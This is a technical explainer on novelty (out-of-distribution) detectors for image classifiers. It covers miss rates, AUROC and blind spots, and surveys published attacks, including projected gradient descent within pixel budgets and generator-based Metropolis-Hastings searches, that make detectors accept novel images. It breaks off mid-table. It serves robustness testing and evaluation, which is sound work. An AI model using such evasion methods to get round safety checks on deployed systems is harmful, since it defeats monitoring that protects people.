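# Searching for the blind spots of novelty detectors

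## Novelty detectors, misses and blind spots

A novelty detector is a function that warns when an input to a machine-learning system is unlike the system's training data. It gives each input a score, higher for less familiar inputs, and flags any input whose score exceeds a threshold. Researchers more often call it an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, because a novel input is one from outside the distribution that supplied the training data. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier that receives a photo of a cat. The classifier has labels only for signs, so any answer it gives about the cat is wrong. A detector in front of the classifier can block the photo before a label such as "yield" or "stop" reaches the car's driving software.

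The right response to a flag depends on the system. The operator of a classifier can discard the input or hand it to a person. For an agent, a system that chooses one action after another, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) lists the options as deferring, intervening or reverting to a safe controller. The paper adds that an agent's actions help determine its later inputs, so an agent that gets no warning can move further into unfamiliar situations.

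Agents also need the warning for another reason. Engineers usually steer an agent with a reward function, a formula that scores what it does, written with certain situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt. Her reward function relies on a terrain recogniser. When the robot comes to lava, the recogniser returns a meaningless class. The reward becomes arbitrary, with no sign that it has stopped reflecting what she wanted, and the robot may drive straight in.

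### Score, threshold and flag

The simplest score comes from the classifier itself. For each kind of sign $k$ the network computes a number $z_k$, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these probabilities to detect novel inputs. The score is $s(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$, written so that higher means less familiar. If a photo of a stop sign gets a probability of 0.98 for "stop", its score is 0.02. If the cat's most probable label is "yield" at 0.55, its score is 0.45, and a threshold of 0.30 flags it. But if the cat's ears look enough like a triangle that "yield" gets 0.90, the score is only 0.10, and the detector misses the cat.

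Such misses are plausible. The exponential in the formula turns modest differences between the $z_k$ into large differences between the probabilities, so the classifier rarely gives the classes similar probabilities, even when the input is nonsense. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

Other detectors compute the score differently. Some measure how far the input's internal features are from those of the training images. Others use a second network, trained to compress and rebuild familiar inputs, and take the rebuilding error as the score. A network trained only on signs, for example, should rebuild a cat badly. All of these detectors reduce the input to one number and compare it with a threshold.

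### What familiar data can settle, and what it cannot

The false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags. Engineers can set it without any novel inputs, such as photos of cats. They score 10,000 photos of signs held out of training, sort the scores, and put the threshold just below the 500th highest. The detector then flags 500 of the 10,000, or 5%.

This carries over to new signs with very few assumptions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the standard result that, with a small correction for sample size, the chance of flagging a fresh familiar input is at most the chosen rate. This holds for any score function, as long as the fresh input comes from the same distribution as the calibration photos. But the guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, so the rate for any one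 sample can exceed the target. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the fact that this rate follows a beta distribution. With a 5% target and 10,000 photos, the true rate is nearly always between 4.5% and 5.5%. With only 100 photos, it could easily be anywhere from 2% to almost 10%. A somewhat stricter threshold can keep the rate under the target with, say, 90% probability. For engineers who want to compare many thresholds on the same photos, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) derives a bound that holds for all thresholds at once.

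The miss rate is the share of novel inputs that the detector fails to flag. It can't be measured from sign photos, however many there are, because it depends on which novel inputs turn up. *GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any familiar distribution, there is some novel distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing. For example, a detector that flags 5% of signs does no better than guessing on any distribution of novel inputs that puts at most 5% of its weight on inputs the detector flags.

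Novelty detection is not always learnable, even when familiar and novel inputs, such as signs and cats, do not overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that any finite sample of signs is consistent with infinitely many borders between familiar and novel, and that no learning procedure can do well on all of them. The paper also gives a positive result under the stronger assumption that a gap of some minimum width separates the familiar inputs from the novel ones. But an engineer who has only familiar data cannot check for the gap.

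Which score is best also depends on the novel distribution. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result that the ideal score is the ratio $p_{\text{novel}}(x)/p_{\text{familiar}}(x)$, the density of the input under the novel distribution divided by its density under the familiar one. No other score misses fewer novel inputs at a given false alarm rate. However, the numerator is unknown in any application where the novelty is a surprise.

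The dangerous kinds of novelty are mostly surprises. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) point out that engineers who had examples of a threat would normally put them into the training data. So the miss rate is easiest to measure for the novelties that least need a detector. Dang and colleagues note that the threshold is usually chosen to let through a high proportion of familiar data, which fixes the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. A lower threshold would catch more novel inputs but also raise more false alarms.

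### Proxy test sets and AUROC

Researchers have no examples of the novelties they fear, so they test on a proxy set, a fixed collection of novel inputs that stands in for them. For the sign classifier, it might be a few thousand cat photos. They then use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to summarise how well the detector's scores separate the proxy set from familiar inputs. AUROC is the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one, so a perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

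For example, suppose four signs score 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and two cats score 0.30 and 0.60. There are eight pairs of one cat and one sign. The first cat outscores three of the signs and the second outscores all four, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector therefore reached 0.90 on random noise that their classifier labelled with 91% confidence, because real digits tended to get even higher confidence.

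AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold, but anyone using a detector must set a threshold. A high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists, as Dang and colleagues put it, but does not ensure that it will be easy to find. It can also hide a detector's complete failure on a small group of inputs. Suppose 99% of the cats score above every sign, and the remaining 1%, all white cats on red cushions, score below every sign. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold that lets even one sign through also lets through every white cat on a red cushion.

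Papers differ in which class they count as positive, so published false positive rates can measure different errors. Paplhám and colleagues count novel inputs as positive, so their false positive rate is the false alarm rate. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts familiar inputs as positive. Its "FPR@TPR95" is therefore the share of novel inputs accepted as familiar when 95% of familiar inputs are accepted, which is the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate.

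A proxy test set is also useful only to the extent that it resembles what the system will encounter. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) warns that a detector can learn to recognise one test dataset rather than novelty. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), changing only the underlying model changed which detector performed best in 7 of 13 settings.

### Misses, confident mistakes and harm

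A novelty detector fails when it misses the cat. That doesn't mean the classifier has also made a confident mistake or that anyone gets hurt, but papers on the subject often conflate the three.

A classifier's mistakes have established names. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost borrowed Donald Rumsfeld's phrases, calling an input on which a model is unsure and wrong a known unknown, and one on which it is confident and wrong an unknown unknown. Unknown unknowns are worse because nobody looks for them. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a system that asks a person about a cat photo only when the model is not certain that the photo shows a cat.

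Unknown unknowns often come in groups. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier whose training photos show black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Colour separates the two animals perfectly in those photos, so the classifier may learn to classify by colour, and it will then confidently label a white dog a cat. White dogs as a class are a blind spot, which is a coherent region of inputs where misses or confident mistakes are common, rather than a single error.

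A miss is the same event as an unknown unknown when the detector is a threshold on the classifier's own confidence and the input belongs to a class that the classifier has no label for. With the score $1 - \max_k p_k(x)$ and a threshold of 0.30, the detector misses the cat exactly when some sign gets a probability of at least 0.70. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) observe in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a classifier cannot be right about a novel class, so the misses on cats are exactly the mistakes the classifier makes about them with at least 70% confidence. In road tests on unfamiliar scenes, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) ran a recogniser with 41 sign classes. The recogniser correctly marked a large blue direction board as unknown, but it gave another input a wrong label at a confidence well above its cut-off of 0.60.

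Misses and unknown unknowns can differ when a detector works by distance between features. Such a detector may flag a cat that the classifier confidently calls "yield", which is an unknown unknown but not a miss. It may also pass a cat on which the classifier hesitates between six signs, which is a miss but a known unknown. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) say the underlying confusion is between doubt about which label fits and doubt about whether any label fits. A half-hidden stop sign causes the first kind of doubt even though it is familiar. Distance-based detectors can also fail because a classifier may not learn the features that would set a novel class apart. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a feature-distance detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above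 chance.

A classifier can also make mistakes on familiar inputs, which a novelty detector should not flag. For example, it might read a muddy but ordinary "50" as "80". Guérin and colleagues measured how much this matters by simulating a perfect novelty detector, one that flags every novel image and no familiar one. They tested it on 18 combinations of dataset, novel classes and network. In most of them, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors because those errors were on familiar images.

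The reverse case is an input that is novel and correctly classified. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photos step by step. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at twice the brightness and 37.9% at four times. Whether the photos at twice the brightness count as novel is a matter of choice. If they do, any that the detector fails to flag is a miss, even though the classifier labelled most photos at that brightness correctly.

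Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) work on software that finds the runway in landing images. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, they distinguish inputs outside the conditions the system was designed for, inputs outside the training distribution, and inputs on which the model goes wrong. They stress that not every threatening input produces a failure. Failures, in turn, don't always cause harm. A car that reads the cat as "no parking" while doing 60 on a main road carries on as before, but one that reads it as "stop" may brake in front of a lorry. The novelties to worry about are hazardous shifts, which are changes in the inputs a system receives in use that lead it to act harmfully if they go unnoticed.

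### Which finds count

There is no ready-made test set of dangerous novelties, but one can search for them. Active search is any procedure that chooses or builds test inputs to find misses or confident mistakes. It produces candidates easily, but many are worthless, so each must pass three tests before anyone acts on it.

An input counts as a miss only if it is really novel. A photo of a cat under a stop sign is not a miss if the classifier outputs "stop", because the sign is in the photo. Published benchmarks also need checking. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* probed a traditional one and found it "not visually clean", but did not estimate how common the contamination is. Searches that generate images need particular care, because the easiest way to lower a novelty score is to make the input less novel. The check is fairly clear-cut for a new class, since a person can say whether the picture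 shows a sign, but for fog, glare or blur someone has to decide how much makes an input novel, and should do so before the search begins.

A missed input must also be able to occur naturally, or someone must be able to produce it. Yoon and colleagues object to tests built on tiny pixel changes because such changes are unlikely to arise naturally. That objection is fair if the concern is weather or stray animals, but an attacker who can tamper with the camera feed can make these changes, and they work against detectors. *HALO* (2025) compared detectors trained on German traffic signs, allowing changes of at most 8 steps on the 255-step scale of each pixel. Most of the detectors did well on clean images but faltered on the altered ones.

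Finally, acting on the input must do harm. Searches skip this test most often, and it requires knowledge of the whole system, not just the classifier. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) includes the test in its definition, under which a state is a blind spot if the agent's learned action there would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent.

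These tests need an oracle, which is a person or process that gives the true label of an input. The searches a tester can use depend on the resources each label requires and on what access the tester has.

| Kind of search | What it looks for | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Altering an input step by step | Misses | Access to the gradients of the detector's score, which give the direction in which to change each pixel |
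| Searching realistic images | Misses | A generator that produces plausible novel images, and the detector's scores for them |
| Paying people to find mistakes | Confident mistakes | Paid people, the model's answers, and trusted judges to check what the people submit |
| Choosing which cases to have checked | Confident mistakes | A pool of unlabelled cases, the model's confidence on each, and an oracle with a limited budget |
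| Probing an agent that acts over time | Unacceptable actions | A simulator, and an oracle that can judge or demonstrate actions |

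## Altering an input step by step until the detector accepts it

A detector that flags a photo of a cat as novel may accept an almost identical photo. A tester with access to the detector's internals can look for one by repeatedly making small changes to the pixels that lower the novelty score, until it drops below the threshold. Researchers call this an adversarial attack, even when the tester is only checking the system.

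### How the attack works

Let $x$ be the novel image, $s$ the detector's score and $\tau$ its threshold. *HALO* defines the attack as a search for a small change $\delta$ that brings the score down to the threshold or below. In most experiments "small" means that no pixel value changes by more than a budget $\varepsilon$:

$$s(x+\delta) \le \tau, \qquad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, from 0 to 255. A budget of 8 lets the search change each value by at most 8, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The altered photo looks much the same to a person, so it still shows a cat and still counts as novel. Without a budget, the search could lower the score by turning the cat into a stop sign.

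The attacker starts from the original photo, $x_0 = x$, and repeats one step. The method is called projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x s(x_t))\big)$$

For each pixel value, the gradient $\nabla_x s$ gives the rate at which the score would rise if that value increased. The attacker uses only the sign of that rate and moves the value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the opposite direction. If the value is now more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves it back to exactly $\varepsilon$ away. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 8$, a value of 120 that decreases at every step reaches 112 after four steps. The fifth step takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 112.

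Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. To a first approximation, the best change within the budget lowers the score by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A colour image 384 pixels on each side has 442,368 values. If changing each value by one step lowers the score by 0.001, changing all of them together lowers it by about 442.

Against a detector that thresholds the classifier's confidence, the attacker can ignore the detector and work on the classifier. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, picked a target class $T$ for each novel image and pushed the classifier towards it. One of the two quantities they minimised was

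$$\max\Big(\max_{k \ne T} z_k - z_T,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where the $z_k$ are the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. This quantity falls as $z_T$ pulls ahead of the others, and it stops falling once the lead reaches $\kappa$. With ten classes and a lead of 5, the probability of $T$ is at least $1/(1+9e^{-5})$, or about 0.94. The novelty score $1-\max_k p_k$ is then at most 0.06, and a detector with a threshold of 0.30 accepts the image. The same optimisation has produced a confident mistake and a miss.

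### Detectors that worked on unaltered images

Sehwag and colleagues attacked 11 networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photos of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) or ImageNet (a large collection of varied photos). They tested two novelty detectors, both on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The first, ODIN, adjusts the input and softens the softmax probabilities before thresholding them. The second relies on a "confidence-calibrated" classifier, which is trained to spread its probability evenly over the classes when the input is a synthetic novel image. Each detector's threshold let 95% of familiar images through.

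On unaltered novel images the detectors caught close to 85%. After 100 steps of PGD, Sehwag and colleagues measured these miss rates:

| Starting images | Budget 8, ODIN | Budget 8, confidence-calibrated | Budget 16, ODIN | Budget 16, confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos from the internet | 81.6% | 42.5% | 98.7% | 45.4% |
| VOC12 (photos of everyday objects) | 74.4% | 47.1% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
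| MNIST | 72.6% | 4.6% | 99.8% | 5.2% |
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 46.4% | 97.4% | 47.5% |
| Random noise | 0% | 20.9% | 4.2% | 21.9% |

Whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on the starting images. Someone who tested ODIN only on noise would have concluded that it resists attack. But when Sehwag and colleagues used a different network, ODIN missed nearly all of the altered noise.

They also attacked a classifier trained on altered familiar images to resist such attacks. With a budget of 8, they could make it assign a randomly chosen class to 22.9% of familiar images, 54.9% of VOC12 photos and 87.9% of noise images. These results suggest that resistance learned from familiar images carries over poorly to novel ones, but they don't count as misses because the test involved no novelty detector.

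### Large pretrained models

By 2022, the best detectors used much larger networks, pretrained on millions of varied images. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) tested whether this made them harder to fool. The familiar images came from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and the novel ones from CIFAR-10. The two sets look alike and differ only in what they show. Humans reach an AUROC of about 0.96 on this task, and the best detectors did slightly better.

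Most of these detectors used a large network called a vision transformer. One measured the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the image's internal features $z$ to the nearest class centre $\mu_k$, adjusted for the spread $\Sigma$ of the training features:

$$s(x) = \min_k\, (z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

A variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the centre of all the training data. Another detector used CLIP, a model that matches images with words, to compare how well an image fitted the names of familiar and novel classes.

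Fort altered 128 novel images, changing each pixel value by at most 1 step out of 255, and left the familiar images unchanged. This limit was an eighth of the smaller one that Sehwag and colleagues used.

| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.971 | 0.718 |
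| CLIP with class names | 0.947 | below 0.10 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector usually scored the altered novel images as more familiar than real familiar images. In one example, the alterations lowered an aeroplane photo's Mahalanobis score from about 2,800, typical of the novel set, to about 600, well inside the familiar range.

Averaging the scores of two networks made detection more robust to attack. With the Mahalanobis distance, detection performance fell to 0.561 and 0.549 for the separate networks but only to 0.687 for the pair. The relative distance raised the pair's result to 0.786, but its advantage was smaller when Fort used photos of house numbers as the novel set. On those photos, performance fell from 0.994 to 0.345 with the ordinary distance and from 0.972 to 0.432 with the relative distance, so detection was no more robust even though the photos were more obviously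 novel.

Image size made the biggest difference. The CIFAR photos are only 32 pixels on each side, and the software enlarges them to 384 before the network processes them. Fort's main attack changed the enlarged image. When he changed the small original instead, the Mahalanobis detector's score fell only to 0.931. Each original pixel controls a block of 144 enlarged ones, so an attacker who works on the original cannot alter the fine detail within a block. An engineer therefore needs to know at which stage of processing an attacker could alter the image. Fort used only 32 images for this comparison. His attacks also ran for only 30 steps, and a more thorough attack might have lowered the score further.

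### How a weak attack makes a detector look safe

A successful attack proves that the detector accepts some input near the original, but a failed attack may mean either that the detector is sound or that the attack was poor. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, point out that even many failed attacks do not rule out a stronger one. They broke two published defences for novelty detectors with better-adapted attacks.

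The confidence-calibrated detector's results are probably due in part to a weak attack. The detector's miss rate levelled off at about 47%, and it stayed well short of 100% even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on how much the attack could change the image. Without that limit, an attacker can replace the cat with any familiar photo that the detector accepts, so the miss rate should have been 100%. PGD often failed to find such images, and Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the gradients carried too little information.

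This problem is called gradient masking, and *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces one cause of it in networks that classify images from ballot papers. These networks were often so confident that the computer stored their probabilities as exactly 1 and 0. This made the gradient zero, so PGD steps left the image unchanged. The networks looked robust until the attack used a different loss formula that gave nonzero gradients.

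The easiest way to check whether an attack is too weak is to run it for longer. Sehwag and colleagues report that a defence called adversarial logit pairing lost almost all of its added robustness when other researchers increased the number of projected gradient descent (PGD) steps. In their own attacks, Sehwag and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps and stopped early only when progress had levelled off.

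It also helps to start from several random points within the budget and keep the lowest score, since PGD only moves downhill and can get stuck in a shallow local minimum. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) used only one random start, and gave the older detectors only 10 steps. Almost all of those detectors still did worse than chance when the attack altered both familiar and novel images.

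Whether an attack targets the classifier's answer or the novelty score can matter even more. A change that makes a classifier confuse a cat with a dog may not affect its confidence, so an attack on the answer can leave the novelty score almost unchanged. OSAD's developers had tested their defence only with attacks on the classifier's answer. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated that test, OSAD had an AUROC of 0.813, but when they attacked its novelty score directly, the AUROC fell to 0.544. Both tests altered familiar images to make them look novel. A direct attack that altered novel images to look familiar, which can make the detector miss them, lowered the AUROC to 0.554.

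Finally, a tester can try attacks that don't need the detector's gradients, such as changes computed on a different network. If one of these beats PGD, PGD was not working properly. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran this check on their own detector. Its AUROC was 0.862 on novel images altered by a direct attack and at least 0.914 on those altered using other networks, so the direct attack was stronger, as expected.

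Defences against adversarial attacks have a poor record against attacks designed to defeat them. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that ten detection methods each failed when attackers optimised against the statistic that method relied on. Seven of nine defences from one conference turned out to depend on masked gradients, and thirteen more later failed in the same way.

### Tests since 2024

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tests 16 novelty detectors against several attacks and criticizes most earlier studies for neglecting robustness to attack. More recent papers do test it, with discouraging results for detectors that were not designed with attacks in mind.

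*HALO* reports tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, CIFAR-100 as the novel set, and 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 8. Where a detector used an unusual score, the attack targeted that score. Under attack, the AUROC of a detector trained on ordinary novel images fell from 0.906 to 0.002. ATOM, whose training included altered novel images, fell from 0.914 to 0.498. HALO, which trains on altered familiar and novel images, fell from 0.834 to 0.675.

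Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, attacked several current detectors on CIFAR-10 with the same budget and number of steps, and averaged the results over six novel datasets. Under attack, the detectors without added protection had AUROCs between about 0.03 and 0.20. Their own method, ROSS, scores many noisy copies of an image and combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. It kept the AUROC between about 0.51 and 0.59, but even its best version missed 82% of the altered novel images at a 5% false alarm rate.

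The ROSS figures may also be optimistic. The main attack lowered the novelty score of the underlying detector, not the score that ROSS computes from the noisy copies. Stoica and colleagues also attacked the ROSS score, but with only 5 noisy copies instead of 25 and a budget of 4, and this did less damage than the plain attack. They argue that with so little noise the plain attack has more precise gradients. That may be right, but attacking the ROSS score directly should work at least as well as attacking the underlying detector's score. Since it worked less well here, a stronger attack on the ROSS score may exist.

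Averaging results over several attacks can understate how vulnerable a detector is. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, object that earlier studies of novelty detectors used only one type of PGD attack. They use five attacks, but their headline results average over all five and a sixth condition with no attack. Meinke and colleagues describe the standard procedure as running every attack on each image and keeping the worst result for the detector. If two attacks each fool a detector on a different half of the images, the average miss rate is 50%, but an attacker who can try both gets 100%.

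### Whether tiny changes matter without an attacker

Yoon and colleagues' objection that such tiny changes are unlikely to arise naturally applies to all of these results. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) similarly argues that security researchers who study a particular set of rules for attackers should give at least one convincing example of a situation in which those rules apply. Letting an attacker change every pixel, but only by up to 8 steps, is a strange rule for road signs, because someone who wanted a car to misread a sign could put up a different one.

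Some attackers do have that freedom, and they don't have to keep their changes within a small budget. Sehwag and colleagues designed custom signs of a kind that a traffic-sign classifier had not been trained on, and optimised them to work under varied lighting, angles and sizes. The classifier gave the printed signs the intended label 95.2% of the time. Results like this are better evidence about attacks on cars than any test with a budget of 8.

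When there is no attacker, the reason to keep changes small is what they reveal about the detector. Meinke and colleagues argue that a novel image is, by definition, far in meaning from anything familiar, so an imperceptible change should not be able to turn it into a familiar one. They don't hold familiar images to the same standard, because some small changes do make a familiar image atypical. Sehwag and colleagues limit the size of the change for a similar reason, to show how close the accepted images are to ordinary novel ones.

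This reply is sound but incomplete, because an altered image can be very close to the original and still be very unlikely to occur by chance. PGD finds the worst direction out of a huge number. Suppose all 442,368 values of a large image affect the score equally. The worst change within the budget shifts every value so that it moves the score the same way, while a random change of the same size shifts about half of them so that they move it the opposite way. The random change typically moves the score by only $1/\sqrt{442{,}368}$ as much, or about 1/665. A detector could therefore accept an altered version of every cat photo and still almost never miss a cat because of camera noise. Fog and glare change many pixels together and by far more than 8 steps, so an attack with a small budget gives little evidence about whether the detector can handle them. A tester who worries about them has to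 search over realistic variations instead.

Making a detector resist attack can also make it worse on unaltered images. HALO's AUROC on these was 0.834, well below ATOM's 0.914. An engineer who expects stray animals but no attackers could miss more of them by choosing the detector that does better under attack. For that engineer, an altered cat that the detector accepts is a reason to distrust the score, but it shouldn't count toward the miss rate.

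## Searching realistic images for ones the detector accepts

A few numbers, such as the thickness of the fog or the tilt of the camera, can describe a realistic change to a photo. A tester can search over those numbers instead of the pixels. Yoon and colleagues designed Evaluation-via-Generation to search this way. It produces realistic variations of a proxy test set and looks for the one with the lowest novelty score.

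### Choosing what may vary

The tester first picks a generator $g$, a function that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. The search space is the set of all images $g(z)$. Yoon and colleagues used three generators, all producing 32-by-32-pixel images.

The affine generator transforms one photo from the proxy set using five numbers: a rotation of up to 45 degrees either way, horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 10 pixels each, a rescaling factor between 0.9 and 1.5, and a slant of up to 30 degrees. The colour generator also takes one photo and uses four numbers to adjust its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Neither generator changes the subject of the photo.

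The third generator is StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns from a collection of images to produce new ones like them. Its input is a point on a sphere in 64 dimensions. Yoon and colleagues trained a StyleGAN2 on each proxy set, which took 24 hours on two graphics cards. A few thousand cat photos won't include every combination of eye and fur colour, but a GAN trained on them can produce some of the missing ones.

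### How the search works

The search treats low-scoring images as more probable than high-scoring ones. With $s$ for the detector's score, it defines a distribution over $z$:

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(-\frac{s(g(z))}{T}\right)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the distribution favours low scores, and as $T$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the lowest-scoring image. Yoon and colleagues rescaled every detector's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on familiar images, and set $T=1$. An image that scores 0 is then about 7.4 times as probable as one that scores 2.

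They drew samples with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Start from a random $z$ and score the image $g(z)$.
2. Propose a new point $z'$ by adding a little random noise to $z$.
3. Move to $z'$ with probability $\min\{1, \exp([s(g(z)) - s(g(z'))]/T)\}$, and otherwise stay put.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 2,000 times in all, and keep the lowest-scoring image along the way.

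A proposal that lowers the score always succeeds. One that raises it by 1 succeeds 37% of the time, and one that raises it by 3 succeeds 5% of the time. (The paper's appendix prints the formula in step 3 with the two scores swapped, which would send the search towards the most suspicious images.)

The reason to use Metropolis-Hastings sampling is that it occasionally accepts a move that raises the score. Coordinate descent, a simpler method, changes one number at a time and keeps only changes that lower the score. Suppose a cat photo scores 2.0 upright, 2.5 at a tilt of 10 degrees and 0.5 at 40 degrees. If coordinate descent starts from the upright photo and takes small steps, it stops there, because every small tilt raises the score. Metropolis-Hastings can pass through 10 degrees and reach 40. In Yoon and colleagues' comparison on house numbers, Metropolis-Hastings found a single lowest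 point, while coordinate descent got stuck at several others. In theory, Metropolis-Hastings eventually visits every part of the search space, but 2,000 steps may not be enough.

Step 3 needs only two scores, since $Z$ cancels out. The search therefore needs no gradients, so it works on detectors whose internals are secret and isn't affected by gradient masking. But in each test, Yoon and colleagues had to run 5,000 separate searches, called chains, which together scored 10 million images. Going by their timings, scoring that many images on one graphics card takes half an hour with the fastest detectors and about three days with the slowest, not counting the time to generate the images.

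### Near-perfect detectors under search

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023) complain that the standard test sets differ arbitrarily from the training data and that the best detectors already get near-perfect results on them. One such test uses CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, as the novel one. Yoon and colleagues chose this test to see whether they could tell the top detectors apart by using a search.

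The paper's text mentions 13 detectors, 10 of them strong, but its table of results has 14, 11 of them strong. Glow, PixelCNN++ and a plain autoencoder (AE) were already known to fail on house numbers. The strong ones are NAE, GOOD, ACET, CEDA, SSD, MD, SNGP, ATOM, OE, ROWL and CSI. The table below gives the AUROC of five of these. MD uses the Mahalanobis distance, NAE is an improved autoencoder, and CSI compares features that a network learned without labels. GOOD and ATOM are classifiers trained to handle small pixel changes.

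| Detector | Unaltered photos | Small pixel changes | Affine search | GAN search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.893 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.616 |
| MD | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.169 |
| GOOD | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.565 | 0.515 |
| NAE | 0.935 | 0.900 | 0.755 | 0.005 |

The column for small pixel changes gives the results of an attack that could change each pixel value by at most 1% of its range. The attack used only scores, so a gradient attack would probably have been more effective.

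Which detector does best depends on the search. Small pixel changes barely lowered ATOM's score, but the GAN search cut it to 0.616. CSI did badly on small pixel changes but had the best results on the other two searches. NAE came third of the 11 detectors under small pixel changes and last under the GAN search. GOOD did worse on tilted and shifted photos than on the pixel changes it was trained to withstand, so robustness to one kind of change is poor evidence of robustness to another.

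Yoon and colleagues think CSI withstands the affine and colour searches because its training used similar transformations. MD had a different advantage, because its developers tune it on examples of the novel set, and Yoon and colleagues did the same with 1,000 house-number photos. An engineer would have no such examples of inputs nobody had anticipated. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, MD scored only 0.796 before any search.

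Under the GAN search, ATOM did better than CSI on faces, the reverse of their order on house numbers. ATOM fell from 0.998 on unaltered faces to 0.771, while CSI fell from 0.890 to 0.484. Under the affine search, CSI was slightly ahead on faces, by 0.892 to 0.867. An engineer choosing between the two would need to know whether to expect odd angles or new faces.

### What a worst-case AUROC measures

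The search chose the house-number images for their low scores, so an AUROC of 0.616 doesn't show that the detector misses a large share of house numbers. Suppose a detector misses one cat image in 1,000. A search that drew 2,000 cat images at random and kept the lowest-scoring one would return a miss about 86% of the time. In a car that met ordinary cats, the detector would still miss only 0.1% of them.

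For the affine and colour searches, the AUROC has a fairly clear meaning. Each chain starts from a different photo, so the result reflects how many photos have some bad angle or colour within the limits. In the GAN search, all the chains explore the same space. If every chain were completely successful, all 5,000 would return the same image, and the AUROC would depend on that image alone. The published figure therefore partly measures how far each chain got in 2,000 steps.

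Yoon and colleagues therefore also report MinRank, the number of familiar test images that score lower than the lowest-scoring novel image found. They used 10,000 familiar images, so a perfect detector gets 10,000, and 0 means that the detector rated some novel image as more familiar than all of them. The results after the search are averages over five runs of 1,000 chains.

| Detector | House numbers, unaltered | House numbers, GAN search | Faces, unaltered | Faces, GAN search |
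|---|---|---|---|---|
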